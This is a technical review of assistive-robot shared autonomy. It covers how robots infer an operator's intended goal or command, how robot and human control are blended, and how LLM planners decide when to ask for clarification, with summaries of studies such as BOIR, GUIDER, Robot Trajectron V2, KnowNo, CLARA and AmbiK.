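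A pilot study in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* supports this. It compared a joystick, a straw and a head array (a set of switches in a wheelchair's headrest) on two computer games. When the researchers restricted the joystick and the head array to the same few commands as the straw, people performed worse with them, and performance became similar across all three devices. A β fitted on one interface may therefore be wrong for the same person on another.

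### The intended command behind the measured one

The noisy-rational model uses a single parameter, β, to account for everything that makes a signal imperfect, so the robot can only treat errors as bad choices. An operator who gives a hard puff in the wrong place may have chosen a poor action, but may also have forgotten what a hard puff does, or tried to give a soft puff and failed.

The main model in *Customized Handling* separates them. It begins with the action the operator wants the robot to perform, such as moving forward or changing modes. She translates this into an intended physical action, such as a soft puff. The interface then measures what she physically did, which may be a hard puff. The robot observes only the measurement and has to reason backwards:

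P(action | measured) ∝ P(action) × Σ [ P(measured | intended) × P(intended | action) ]

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the sum runs over every physical action she might have intended. P(action) describes how likely an operator is to want each action at this point in the task. P(intended | action) describes how well she remembers which puff or sip does what, and P(measured | intended) describes how often her breath comes out differently from what she meant.

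For example, suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward and a hard puff changes the mode. The robot is halfway along a straight corridor and already in the right mode, so there is a 95% chance that the operator wants to keep moving and a 5% chance that she wants to change modes. She remembers the commands perfectly, but a puff she intends to be soft comes out hard 15% of the time, and one she intends to be hard comes out hard 90% of the time. The straw registers a hard puff. Multiplying the chance of each intention by the chance that it produces a hard puff gives 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.143 for moving forward and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 for changing modes. There is therefore a 76% chance that she wanted to go forward, even though the robot received a clear command to change modes.

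At a corner, where moving on and changing modes are equally plausible, the same hard puff gives an 86% chance that she meant to change modes. The robot interprets the same signal differently depending on the location.

The robot overrides a command only if its inference differs from the measured command and the entropy of the inference is below a threshold. The researchers tried two kinds of override: "filtered" assistance, which blocks the command, and "corrective" assistance, which replaces it with the inferred one.

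Ten people tested this with a straw and a simulated robot that could move in two directions and rotate. To personalize the model, the researchers first measured each participant's errors. They showed an action and asked which sip or puff would produce it, then asked for a particular sip or puff and recorded what the participant produced. Each person then completed 36 navigation trials of up to 50 seconds each, 12 under each type of assistance and 12 with none.

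Corrective assistance shortened the trials, raised the share that participants finished in time and reduced the workload they reported. Trials with filtered assistance took the longest, longer even than those without help. The researchers suggest that this was because the robot's three modes were arranged in a circle. Without help, someone who kept switching in the wrong direction would still reach the right mode after two switches, but the filter blocked each of these attempts and kept them in the same mode. Participants nevertheless rated filtered assistance as easier to use than no assistance.

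The robot's path to the target was fixed in advance, which made it much easier to tell which action the operator should want next. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can recover an intended command when the goal and route are known. In everyday use, it would have to infer the goal from the same unreliable commands it is trying to correct.

Simulations in Gopinath's dissertation suggest that forgetting the commands is a bigger problem than breathing errors. When simulated operators picked the physical action at random 10% of the time and their breath was random 10% of the time, the model identified the intended command in 93% of cases. This fell to 45% when they picked the action at random 70% of the time, but it did not fall when their breath was random 70% of the time instead. Gopinath concludes that operators need training in what each command does before a robot starts to correct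 them.

### Mobile robots and blocked routes

The same recursive reasoning works for a robot that drives around a building. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2021) presents a method called Bayesian Operator Intent Recognition (BOIR) for disaster response and remote inspection. The candidate goals are places the operator may want to inspect, such as a victim's location, and the robot has a map that shows them all.

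BOIR is a hidden Markov model with Δ set to 0.2. For each place, it uses the angle between the robot's heading and the place, and the length of the path there according to a route planner, rather than scoring the operator's commands directly. Each measurement enters the likelihood as exp(−z ÷ w), where z is the measurement scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and w is a weight. This has the same form as the noisy-rational model, with −z as Q and 1 ÷ w as β. Panagopoulos and colleagues set w to 0.6 for the angle and 0.4 for the path length, which gives path length more influence because w divides the measurement.

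Path length matters because a room on the other side of a wall may be two metres away in a straight line but thirty metres away by the corridor. A method that uses straight-line distance will favour that room whenever the robot passes it.

The operator can also click on her goal on a map. A click multiplies the goal's probability by a factor that starts at 0.95 and falls steadily to 0.35 over ten seconds, with the remaining weight spread over the other goals. The click therefore has the most influence at first, and the evidence from the robot's movement then becomes more important.

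Panagopoulos and colleagues compared BOIR with Jain and Argall's distance-only method and with an older formula developed for wheelchairs. Four experienced operators drove a simulated Husky, a four-wheeled robot, through four scenarios, five times each. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions.

| Scenario | BOIR | BOIR with clicks | Distance only | Wheelchair formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
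| Change of goal midway, simple map | 85.3 | – | 61.6 | 89.1 |
| One goal behind obstacles | 94.0 | – | 17.9 | 54.0 |
| Three goals in sequence | 67.7 | 91.5 | 56.5 | 54.6 |
| Two of five goals, chosen at random | 65.0 | 95.6 | 33.3 | 57.6 |

The effect of the walls was clearest in the scenario with obstacles, where the distance-only method was right 17.9% of the time. It also gave high probabilities to wrong goals, with a log-loss of 5.0 against 0.13 for BOIR. On the simple map, where the layout mattered less, the older wheelchair formula was slightly better than BOIR.

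These results don't show that BOIR is better than Jain and Argall's full method, because the comparison used only the distance-based version and left out the one that models the operator's commands. The distance-only method also came from work on tabletop arms, where a straight line is usually a fair estimate of the route. The team chose BOIR's settings by hand and tested them with only four people, all proficient with similar robots.

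BOIR did worse when goals lined up. In the scenario with three goals in sequence, the robot started facing the second goal, but the operator wanted to visit another one first. The paths to both were about equally long, so the angle determined the prediction, which was wrong. Clicks, which identify the goal directly, fixed most of these errors.

### Building the candidate set from a camera

Jain and Argall's method and BOIR both need a complete list of goals in advance. In a kitchen, someone would have to update the list every time an object appeared or moved. In *GUIDER*, published in August 2026, Kenny, Contreras and colleagues describe a system that builds its own list of candidate goals from camera images. They call it "goal-free", meaning that nobody specifies the goals beforehand.

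GUIDER (Global User Intent Dual-phase Estimation for Robots) uses a colour and depth camera on the robot's wrist. One neural network marks the parts of the image that stand out, and another divides the image into separate objects. The software discards anything more than a metre away and anything within one to three centimetres of the table surface, where labels and small bumps had caused false detections. It then checks which of the remaining regions the gripper could grasp. These become the candidate goals, and the software raises or lowers their probabilities as the hand moves.

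An earlier study had tested the system in simulation. In the new study, one operator used a joystick to control a Franka Panda arm, seeing it only through cameras. The tasks were making tea, fetching medicine and packing belongings into a bag, and they involved 20 grasps in total. The robot gave no help. Kenny and colleagues recorded the sessions and later replayed them through GUIDER with the original timing.

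The true target was in the candidate set for all 20 grasps. On average, GUIDER identified it after 3.7 seconds, which was 49.6 seconds before the operator first tried to grasp it. From then on, its prediction was correct 96.4% of the time on average. Predictions were least stable for tea bags, which were small, alike and close together. In one trial, GUIDER identified the right tea bag immediately, but its prediction was correct for only 67% of the remaining time.

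The 3.7 seconds is the time until the first sustained correct prediction, which Kenny and colleagues could identify because they knew the target. In real use the target is unknown, so a robot might have to wait longer before it could safely act. In three of the 20 grasps the time was zero, so GUIDER's prediction was correct before the hand had moved. That may reflect how prominent the object was in the image more than anything the operator did. The perfect score for the candidate set is hard to judge, because a large enough set would nearly always contain the target and the paper gives no candidate counts.

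The long margin before the grasp was also partly due to the set-up. The operator worked from video, and the team had limited the arm's speed for safety, so a typical grasp took almost a minute. Before each one, the operator held the arm still for ten seconds while the system analysed the scene.

That analysis takes an average of 4.9 seconds, including about two seconds to separate the objects. Updating the probabilities takes 0.00015 seconds, so nearly all the delay comes from identifying the candidates. GUIDER keeps the set of candidates fixed until it analyses the scene again, so the set doesn't include any object that someone puts on the table in the meantime.

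In the two-cup example, such a system could add the bowl behind the cups to its list of candidates if a camera could see the bowl. But the candidates are only places to grasp, so GUIDER would still not distinguish between an operator who wants to drink from a cup and one who wants to pass it on.

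## How does the robot act before it is sure of the goal?

A robot that helps an operator must send its motors a command at every update, often 10 or 20 times a second, even though several goals are still plausible for much of the movement. The robot could leave her in full control until one goal passes a threshold, as Fu and colleagues' arm does, but then it gives no early help. It can instead mix some of its own motion into hers, or look for a motion that is useful whichever goal she has.

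### Linear blending

The usual way to mix the commands is linear blending:

executed command = (1 − α) × operator's command + α × robot's command

The weight α ranges from 0, where the operator has full control, to 1, where the robot does. Suppose the operator pushes straight ahead at 10 centimetres a second. The robot rates the left cup as the more likely goal, and its command is 9 centimetres a second forward and 4 to the left. If α is 0.25, the hand moves forward at 9.75 centimetres a second and left at 1. If α is 0.75, it moves forward at 9.25 and left at 3.

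Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, calls this rule a de facto standard. The paper lists some of the many rules of thumb that designers use to set the weight, such as basing it on the smoothness of the motion or the reliability of the operator. Designers often let α rise with the robot's confidence in its guess, as *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* proposed in 2012.

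That still leaves open how strongly α should respond to the robot's confidence. A timid robot adds little of its own motion even when it is fairly confident, while an aggressive one adds a lot even when it is unsure. The difference matters a great deal if the robot has guessed wrong. Suppose the operator pushes right at 10 centimetres a second and the robot commands 10 to the left. With α at 0.2, the hand still moves right, at 6. At 0.5 it stands still. At 0.8 it moves left at 6, and if 10 is her top speed, she can't prevent this by pushing harder.

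The user study in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* examined the type of arbitration together with the difficulty of the task and the correctness of the robot's prediction. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded that the right amount of help varies with the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and with who the user is. Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, cite this work for the finding that help in the wrong direction can add to the operator's workload, because she has to fight it.

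Aggressive help is therefore most useful when the task is hard and the robot guesses the goal correctly. But the robot cannot check whether its guess is right, and an operator struggling with a hard task probably gives noisier commands, which make the guess less accurate.

The measure of confidence can also be poor. Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments used 1 − d ÷ D, where d is the distance from the hand to the nearest target and D is a cut-off beyond which confidence is zero. If two cups are 10 centimetres apart and the cut-off is 40 centimetres, a hand midway between them and 10 centimetres back is about 11 centimetres from each. The formula gives a confidence of 0.72, although the robot may be unable to tell which cup the operator wants.

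### When the average of two safe commands is unsafe

Trautman's main objection to linear blending is that the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. *Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single obstacle. If the robot's controller steers left around it and the user steers right, the blend of the two can run straight into it.

Changing α does not solve the problem. If the two commands have similar weights, the vehicle may hit the obstacle. If the robot's command dominates, it overrides the operator's safe choice, and if hers dominates, she gets no help.

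Trautman's alternative is to keep several possible routes in play and choose among them with the operator's commands in view. His model gives a joint probability to the operator's path, the robot's path and the paths of any people or obstacles nearby:

joint probability ∝ agreement × P(operator's path | her commands) × P(robot's path, others' paths | sensor data)

The agreement term is large when the robot's path is close to the operator's. The last term is larger for paths that are safe and efficient. The robot looks for the combination of paths that maximises the whole product, then follows its own path from that combination.

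Suppose an operator is driving a powered wheelchair towards a pillar. The robot has found two safe routes, one a metre to the left of the pillar's centre and the other a metre to the right. It gives the left route a weight of 0.6, because that route is slightly shorter, and the right route 0.4. The operator is heading for a point 0.8 metres to the right of the centre. An equal blend of her path and the robot's preferred route passes 0.1 metres to the left of the centre, so the wheelchair hits the pillar.

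The joint model multiplies each route's weight by its agreement with the operator. If agreement falls off as exp(−distance²), the left route, 1.8 metres from her heading, gets 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.02. The right route, 0.2 metres from her heading, gets 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.38, so the robot goes right.

Linear blending turns out to be a special case of this model. Trautman derives it by taking the operator's command at face value and keeping only one of the robot's routes, which he represents as a bell curve. The agreement term is a bell curve too, and the product of two bell curves is a third whose peak is a weighted average of their peaks. The weight on the robot's command is

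α = γ ÷ (γ + σ)

where σ is the variance of the robot's planned path and γ sets how far the robot may stray from the operator. Averaging is thus the right answer when there is only one sensible route. It goes wrong when there are two and the model has thrown one away.

A second objection applies to systems that infer the operator's goal from her commands, plan a path to that goal, and then average the path with her commands. Trautman points out that these systems use her commands twice, and calls this statistically unsound. A designer could reply that the second use is meant to keep the operator in control, not to serve as evidence about her goal. But then choosing the averaging weight α means deciding how much authority the robot should have, and a 0.7 probability that it has inferred the right goal does not by itself justify giving it 70% of the control.

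Trautman also proves that linear blending is generally suboptimal when there are several plausible paths. He measures optimality by his own joint model, so the proof will not persuade someone who rejects that model. The collision with the pillar doesn't depend on the model, however. He acknowledges that he ran no experiments.

### Leaving the choice to the operator where paths divide

Oh and colleagues still blend human and robot control, but the balance depends on whether the robot's plans for different goals disagree. Their system computes a movement towards each candidate goal, represents it as a bell-shaped curve over directions, and adds the curves together, weighted by the belief in each goal. If the sum has one peak, the plans agree or one goal clearly dominates, and the robot should take more control. If it has several peaks, the robot is at what they call a decision point, and the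 operator should take more control.

This differs from raising α as the robot's confidence grows. When two cups are far ahead in nearly the same direction, the robot can help even though it doesn't know which cup the operator wants. If there is an obstacle ahead, the operator gets more control when the movements towards the plausible goals pass it on different sides.

The system learned this behaviour by trial and error in a simulation of a Baxter robot reaching for objects on a table. It received 10 points for reaching the object and lost 10 for hitting the obstacle. It also lost points for departing from the operator's command at decision points and, elsewhere, for departing from the best movement towards the operator's true goal, which was looked up after each attempt. The trained system did better than direct control, but every operator in the experiments was a computer program. The results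 therefore don't show how people would react to control passing back and forth, which might annoy them.

### Choosing the action with the lowest expected cost

Javdani and colleagues drop the separate steps of guessing and blending. They treat assistance as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model for choosing actions when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part here is the operator's goal. Finding the best action in a POMDP is usually too slow for a robot that must respond at once, so they use an approximation called hindsight optimization:

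expected cost of action *a* = Σ [ b(g) × C(a, g) ]

Here b(g) is again the belief, and C(a, g) is the cost of taking action *a* now and then finishing the task as well as possible for someone who wants *g*. The robot favours actions that make the sum small. In the experiment, C also included a penalty for departing from the operator's command.

If the cost function is the distance left to travel, each goal pulls the hand towards itself equally, and the robot's help is the average of these pulls, weighted by the robot's belief in each goal. The table shows this for two cups 10 centimetres apart, with the hand midway between them. A pull of 1 is the full help the robot would give if it knew the goal.

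| Distance back from the cups | Forward pull | Leftward pull, belief in left cup 0.5 | Leftward pull, belief in left cup 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 20 cm | 0.97 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 5 cm | 0.71 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 0 cm | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

At 60 centimetres, the robot can give nearly all of its help without favouring either cup. A blending robot whose α depends on the gap between the two probabilities would give no help at a belief of 0.5. When the robot is directly between the cups, hindsight optimization behaves much like blending, and its help grows in proportion to its confidence.

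A cost function that includes collisions could also keep the robot from hitting the pillar, because it would rank that action last whatever the operator's goal. The cost function in Javdani and colleagues' experiment was based only on distance and did not include collisions.

### Why hindsight optimization never tests a guess

A robot can sometimes act in order to learn. It might edge towards the left cup and watch whether the operator pushes back, or move to a spot from which the two cups lie in clearly different directions, so that her next push is easier to interpret. Hindsight optimization gives no credit for this. The reason lies in how it estimates the cost of everything after the current action. Compare the exact calculation with the approximation:

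exact: cost now + average over her possible next signals of [ lowest cost given the belief after that signal ]

approximate: cost now + average over goals of [ lowest cost if the robot knew the goal ]

Only the first line includes her next signal. The approximation assumes that the robot will learn the goal right after this action, whatever the action is, so it gives an action no credit for helping to reveal the goal. Two actions that leave the hand equally far from the cups get the same score, even if one would make her goal much clearer from her next push.

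Javdani and colleagues consider this a good trade-off for shared autonomy because the operator moves the joystick continuously, so the robot keeps receiving information without having to seek it. They also expect that people would find it frustrating if a robot opposed them in order to learn something. The approximation is fast, but it can fail when the operator stops. If she lets go of the joystick with the robot's hand midway between the cups and its belief evenly split, the robot has no reason to act and can wait there indefinitely. Gopinath and Argall's mode-switching algorithm instead seeks information by choosing the control mode in which her next movement will be most informative.

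### Faster, but less popular

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with blending by having ten people use two joysticks to steer a robot arm to a canteen, a block and a cup. All ten had experience in robotics, but none had used this system. Each person grasped each object once with each method, and half started with blending. The blending method used Dragan and Srinivasa's distance-based measure of confidence.

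People finished significantly faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joysticks significantly less. But when asked whether they would like to use each system, they rated blending higher, at an average of 4.9 out of 7 against 4.1 for hindsight optimization. Their average preference was 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization. Neither preference result was statistically significant. Javdani and colleagues had expected people to clearly prefer hindsight optimization, because earlier studies, including Dragan and Srinivasa's, had found that people would give up some control for speed.

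The participants knew they were faster. One said so and added, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". They felt more in control with blending, although the two methods scored closer on whether the robot did what they wanted.

Some of those who liked hindsight optimization had changed how they controlled the robot, letting it move mostly on its own and pushing the joystick only to correct it. One never used one joystick axis in any of the three trials, because the robot was already moving along it towards all the objects. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot's motion. In one such person's recording, the robot's motion would have conflicted with the commands even if the robot had known the goal. This suggests part of the dissatisfaction came from how the robot approached the object, and that better guesses about the goal would not have removed that part.

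Hindsight optimization was also faster partly because it helped from the starting position, while blending did nothing until the hand was near an object. A blending system with a different measure of confidence might have started earlier and closed some of the gap.

To make the robot seem less like it has a mind of its own, Chen and colleagues let the operator feel what it has inferred. Their 2026 system still uses a linear blend, but the arm also resists or assists the operator depending on which way she pushes. While confidence is below a threshold, the arm only resists, and it resists least in the direction the robot favours. When confidence is at half the threshold, pushing in the opposite direction meets three times as much resistance. Above the threshold, the arm actively pulls towards the inferred goal. In user studies with two kinds of controller, this improved performance and people's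 experience compared with ordinary shared autonomy.

### A grasp that suits several tasks

A robot can redirect a reaching movement at the next update, but a grasp commits it to one way of holding the object. If it takes a cup by the handle and the operator then wants to pass the cup to someone, the robot may have to put the cup down and grasp it again. Bowman and colleagues' argument for considering several possible tasks while grasping is strongest in cases like this.

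Hindsight optimization allows for several ways to grasp an object. In one illustration, Javdani and colleagues use 16 hand positions for grasping a ball and set the cost of the goal to the lowest cost among them. This assumes that the operator is happy with any of the positions. If what she plans to do next matters, the tasks can serve as the goals, and the robot can score each grasp by its expected cost.

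Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to drinking and 0.4 to passing the cup on. The penalties below are invented, and 10 is the penalty for having to put the cup down and grasp it again.

| Grasp | Cost if she drinks | Cost if she passes it on | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the handle | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| By the rim, from above | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Around the side | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |

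A robot that plans only for the most probable task takes the handle. The grasp around the side is not the best for either task, but it has the lowest expected cost, and this holds while the probability of drinking is between about 0.27 and 0.78. Outside that range, one of the specialised grasps is better.

Here the robot has to compare whole grasps and pick one instead of averaging them. A hand position halfway between the handle and the rim may not hold the cup at all, just as the path between two safe routes may lead into the pillar.

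Hindsight optimization's assumption that the goal is about to become known is also riskier for grasps. If the robot could learn the task in two seconds, waiting might be better than settling for a compromise grasp. An exact calculation would weigh the delay against the chance of learning more, but hindsight optimization counts only the delay.

### Learning the possible routes

Trautman's model needs a set of plausible routes and a probability for each. Robot Trajectron V2, which Song and colleagues built for steering around obstacles, learns to predict both from examples. Its neural network takes the robot's recent movement and a map of obstacles and possible goals, and predicts how the movement is likely to continue. It outputs distinct manoeuvres, such as going left or right around an obstacle, each with a probability and its own bell curve of likely velocities.

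These predictions form the prior, and the operator's command then updates it in two ways. Manoeuvres that explain the command well gain probability, as in Bayes's rule. Within each manoeuvre, the predicted velocity also shifts towards the command by a fraction

K = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + interface variance)

If the interface's variance is three times the prediction's, the velocity moves a quarter of the way towards the command. This is still a linear blend, with α = 1 − K, but the system blends the command with each manoeuvre separately, so it never averages left with right. The weight also follows from how noisy the interface is and how predictable the movement is, although designers may set the interface's variance by hand.

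Finally, the system tries out many variations on each manoeuvre, rejects those that would cause a collision, and carries out the first step of the best remaining one. In a simulation without a human operator, this check raised the success rate over 100 runs from 93% to 100% and cut the collision rate from 6% to zero.

Song and colleagues then had 26 people steer a simulated robot with four arrow keys, doing 20 trials with each of three methods in random order. One method was direct control, and another combined hindsight optimization with a force that pushed the robot away from obstacles.

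| Method | Reached the goal | Collided | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 94.6% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Hindsight optimization with a repelling force | 94.2% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Robot Trajectron V2 | 97.3% | 0% | 2.7% |

People were also faster with Robot Trajectron V2 than with either alternative, and this time the fastest method was also the most popular. Nineteen of the 26 participants chose it as their favourite, and only one chose hindsight optimization. Participants complained that hindsight optimization was too aggressive. It sometimes pulled the robot towards objects near the true goal, or held it back when it had to pass through one object's position to reach another. They also felt less safe with it than with direct control, although the collision rates were almost the same.

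The comparison is weak evidence against hindsight optimization itself, because the repelling force that Song and colleagues added made the robot bounce in narrow passages, and users made this worse when they tried to correct it. The comparison also does not show how much Robot Trajectron V2 gains from handling manoeuvres separately, because only that system had the collision check.

People could not finish 2.7% of trials, about 14 of 520, and these failures did not occur under direct control. In some, the robot blocked a user who wanted to go around an obstacle another way. In others, it became overconfident about the wrong object and trapped the user near it. Song and colleagues attribute these failures to the training data. The network learned from 900,000 paths produced by a planning program, so it gave little probability to routes that people take but the program does not. They expect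 that training on a particular user's own movements would help, but collecting enough of them is expensive.

They also tested the system with monkeys that steered through brain implants, a much noisier interface than a keyboard. With a fixed obstacle, two monkeys reached the target in 71.5% of trials with help and 42.0% without. When the obstacle appeared partway through the movement, one monkey succeeded in 79.4% of trials with help and 57.1% without. The system also took over completely for 150 milliseconds whenever a command was about to cause a collision, which probably accounts for some of the gain.

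The result reversed when the target moved partway through a trial. The same monkey then succeeded in 67.4% of trials with help and 79.7% without. The system could adapt and follow if the monkey turned soon after the change, but by the time of a late turn, its confidence in the predicted destination was already high and it overrode the monkey's command.

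## How does a robot settle what a spoken or written instruction refers to?

An instruction can name things, but the robot still has to match each phrase to something around it. In *Understanding Natural Language Commands for Robotic Navigation and Mobile Manipulation*, Tellex, Kollar and colleagues (2011) used a probabilistic model to do this for a robotic forklift. The model uses the grammar of a command such as "put the pallet on the truck" to divide it into phrases. It learns how well each phrase fits different objects, places and movements from example commands paired with forklift actions. It then picks the combination of objects, places and movements whose scores have the highest product.

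Some models use each phrase in a command to help interpret the others. Suppose a robot is told to "put the pallet on the truck" when there are two pallets and one is already on the truck. "The pallet" could refer to either, but the command makes sense only for the pallet that is not yet on the truck. These models have difficulty with words that were not in their training commands, because they have little information about what those words mean.

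Large language models have a wide vocabulary and a good deal of general knowledge. In a typical planner, software gives the model the operator's instruction and a list of the objects the robot's camera has detected, and the model writes the next step. If the instruction is ambiguous, the model may well write a step anyway. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. Picking the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

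### Why a model's confidence needs calibration

To decide when to ask, the robot needs a measure of the language model's uncertainty. The model can output its confidence as a percentage or a word such as "certain". With some models, the software can also read the probability assigned to each possible next word.

The robot can't use either number directly as its belief, because the number may not match how often the model is right. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the choices it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. An overconfident model might be right about only half of them, and a robot that relied on it would rarely ask for clarification and often make mistakes.

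An underconfident model can make a robot ask for help too often. In one experiment, Ren and colleagues tried a simple rule in which the robot kept the most probable options until their probabilities added up to the target success rate, and asked for help if it had kept more than one. With a target of 75%, it asked at 87% of steps. When they lowered the target to 58%, its plans were still right 76% of the time, so the target was a poor guide to the success rate the robot would achieve.

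A language model computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so a long description of an action tends to get a lower probability than a short one, even if the long one describes the better plan.

### KnowNo step by step

KnowNo, Ren and colleagues' method, avoids the problem of length by turning the decision into a multiple-choice question. The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, meaning "an option not listed here". The model then chooses one letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter becomes that option's score.

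The next step is to find out what these scores are worth. The designer collects scenarios in which the intended action is known and records the score the model gives to the correct option in each. The threshold comes from these recorded scores:

threshold = the *k*-th highest score of a correct option, where *k* = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

N is the number of scenarios and ε is the failure rate the designer will accept. If N is 400 and ε is 15%, *k* is 341. The threshold is then the 341st highest score, which 341 of the 400 correct options meet or exceed. Statisticians call this technique conformal prediction.

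In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the model gives these scores for the instruction about the bowl:

| Option | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.45 | Yes |
| B. Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.40 | Yes |
| C. Put the metal bowl in the sink | 0.07 | No |
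| D. Put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.05 | No |
| E. An option not listed here | 0.03 | No |

Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the operator means. If she had said "the plastic bowl", option B might have scored 0.9 and the robot would have gone ahead. But if the model had scored the metal bowl at 0.65 and the plastic one at 0.2 for the original instruction, only the metal bowl would have remained, and the robot would have put it in the microwave without asking.

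Option E covers cases where the model has not listed what the operator wants. If E scores high enough, she can tell the robot what it is, but this requires the model to detect that its list may be incomplete.

A set of 400 scenarios could also be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues calibrate for a slightly stricter target. By their formula, they must calibrate for about 89% to be 99% confident that a promised rate of 85% will hold. Labelling the scenarios took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

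In an office kitchen, a mobile robot using KnowNo had to pick up objects and sometimes put them in a drawer or the right waste bin. The target was a correct plan in 85% of trials. The robot chose a correct plan in 87% and asked for help in 67%. With the simple rule, adjusted to reach the same accuracy, it asked for help in 81%. A robot that never asked chose correctly in 62%.

They also repeated the calculation, without moving a robot, using GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was biased towards the letters D and E whatever the options were. The results still met the target, but the help rate rose to 86%. Calibration compensates for a poor model by lowering the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more questions.

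### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo's guarantee is an average over cases like those used for calibration, so an 85% target doesn't mean that the robot has an 85% chance of being right about any particular instruction. Suppose 70% of instructions are clear and the robot gets all of them right, while 30% are ambiguous and it gets only half of those right. Its overall success rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, which meets the target.

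The average also treats all mistakes alike, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting a toy block on the wrong side of a plate. A designer who cares more about the microwave mistake needs a method that takes harm into account.

The guarantee no longer holds if the cases change. A threshold set in one kitchen may be wrong for a workshop, or for the same kitchen after the operator's father moves in and describes things differently. Derner (2026) makes this objection to such methods in *CATWAY*. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its calibration examples in the home where it will work. That would help with differences between places, but the robot would have to collect new examples after a large change.

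The guarantee also assumes that the list of objects is correct, that the operator answers the robot's questions correctly, and that the robot can carry out the plan. The last assumption did not always hold in the kitchen trials, where the plan was right in 87% of trials but the robot completed the task in only 76%.

### Separating ambiguous commands from impossible ones

A language model may also be uncertain because the robot cannot do what the operator wants, and then asking "which one?" does not help. In *CLARA*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2023) try to distinguish clear, ambiguous and infeasible commands. Their example is "he looks tired, can you help him?", said in a room with coffee, a coffee machine, water and bread. The command is clear for a cooking robot, which should make coffee, but it is ambiguous for a massage robot and may be infeasible for a cleaning robot.

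CLARA measures uncertainty by how much the model's answers vary. It gives the model the same command 15 times, each time with different worked examples in the prompt and the objects in a different order. If the command is "pick a block" and there are three blocks, the model may answer yellow, then red, then blue. CLARA converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates the average distance between answers. For a clear command the answers should be nearly the same, so the distance is small.

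Park and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the distances for commands already known to be clear, so about a fifth of clear commands will also count as uncertain. For each uncertain command, a second prompt describes the robot's abilities and asks the model whether the robot could perform the task. If the model answers yes, CLARA treats the command as ambiguous, and the model writes a question for the operator. CLARA measures the uncertainty again after the operator answers. If the model answers no, CLARA treats the command as infeasible.

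Unlike KnowNo, CLARA doesn't need access to the model's internal probabilities, which many companies don't provide, but it offers no guarantee. Park and colleagues tested it on their own set of commands for cooking, cleaning and massage robots. With InstructGPT, the best of the three OpenAI and Meta models they tried, CLARA put 71% of the commands in the right category, compared with 53% for the best alternative method. CLARA's accuracy fell to 56% with GPT-3.5 and 45% with a small version of Meta's LLaMA. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the commands, so they may be less varied than what people really say.

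An ambiguous command produces varied answers only if the model has no strong bias towards one option. A model biased towards metal bowls might choose the metal one all 15 times, and CLARA would then classify the command as clear.

### Results on AmbiK

These methods did much worse on harder tasks. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, and the two instructions in each pair differ as little as possible. In a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one, for example, one instruction might tell the robot to pour coffee into the ceramic mug, and the other just into a mug. A good method should ask for clarification only on the second.

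When an instruction leaves something out, Ivanova and colleagues expect the robot to ask if the answer depends on the person's preferences, as with which mug to use, but not if common sense or basic safety knowledge settles it, as with which appliance to use to toast bread.

KnowNo and other methods were tested with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two of Meta's Llama models. The table shows how often the robot asked for help when it used KnowNo.

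| Model | Clear instructions | Preferences | Common sense | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% |

With one conformal method, the robot never asked for clarification when it used the GPT models, and asked about half the time with the Llama models, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. Another conformal method, LofreeCP, uses a model's repeated answers instead of its internal probabilities. With Llama-2-7B, it asked about almost every instruction, including the clear ones. When the model labeled its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" instead, the robot asked no questions.

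Ivanova and colleagues think the GPT models rarely triggered questions because they scored one option much higher than the rest. But calibration should have corrected for that, because it used examples from the same collection and aimed for the options KnowNo kept to include a correct action 80% of the time. With GPT-3.5, those options contained only 28% of the expected keywords for clear instructions and 6% for instructions that depended on preferences. Keyword matching may miss some correct answers, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

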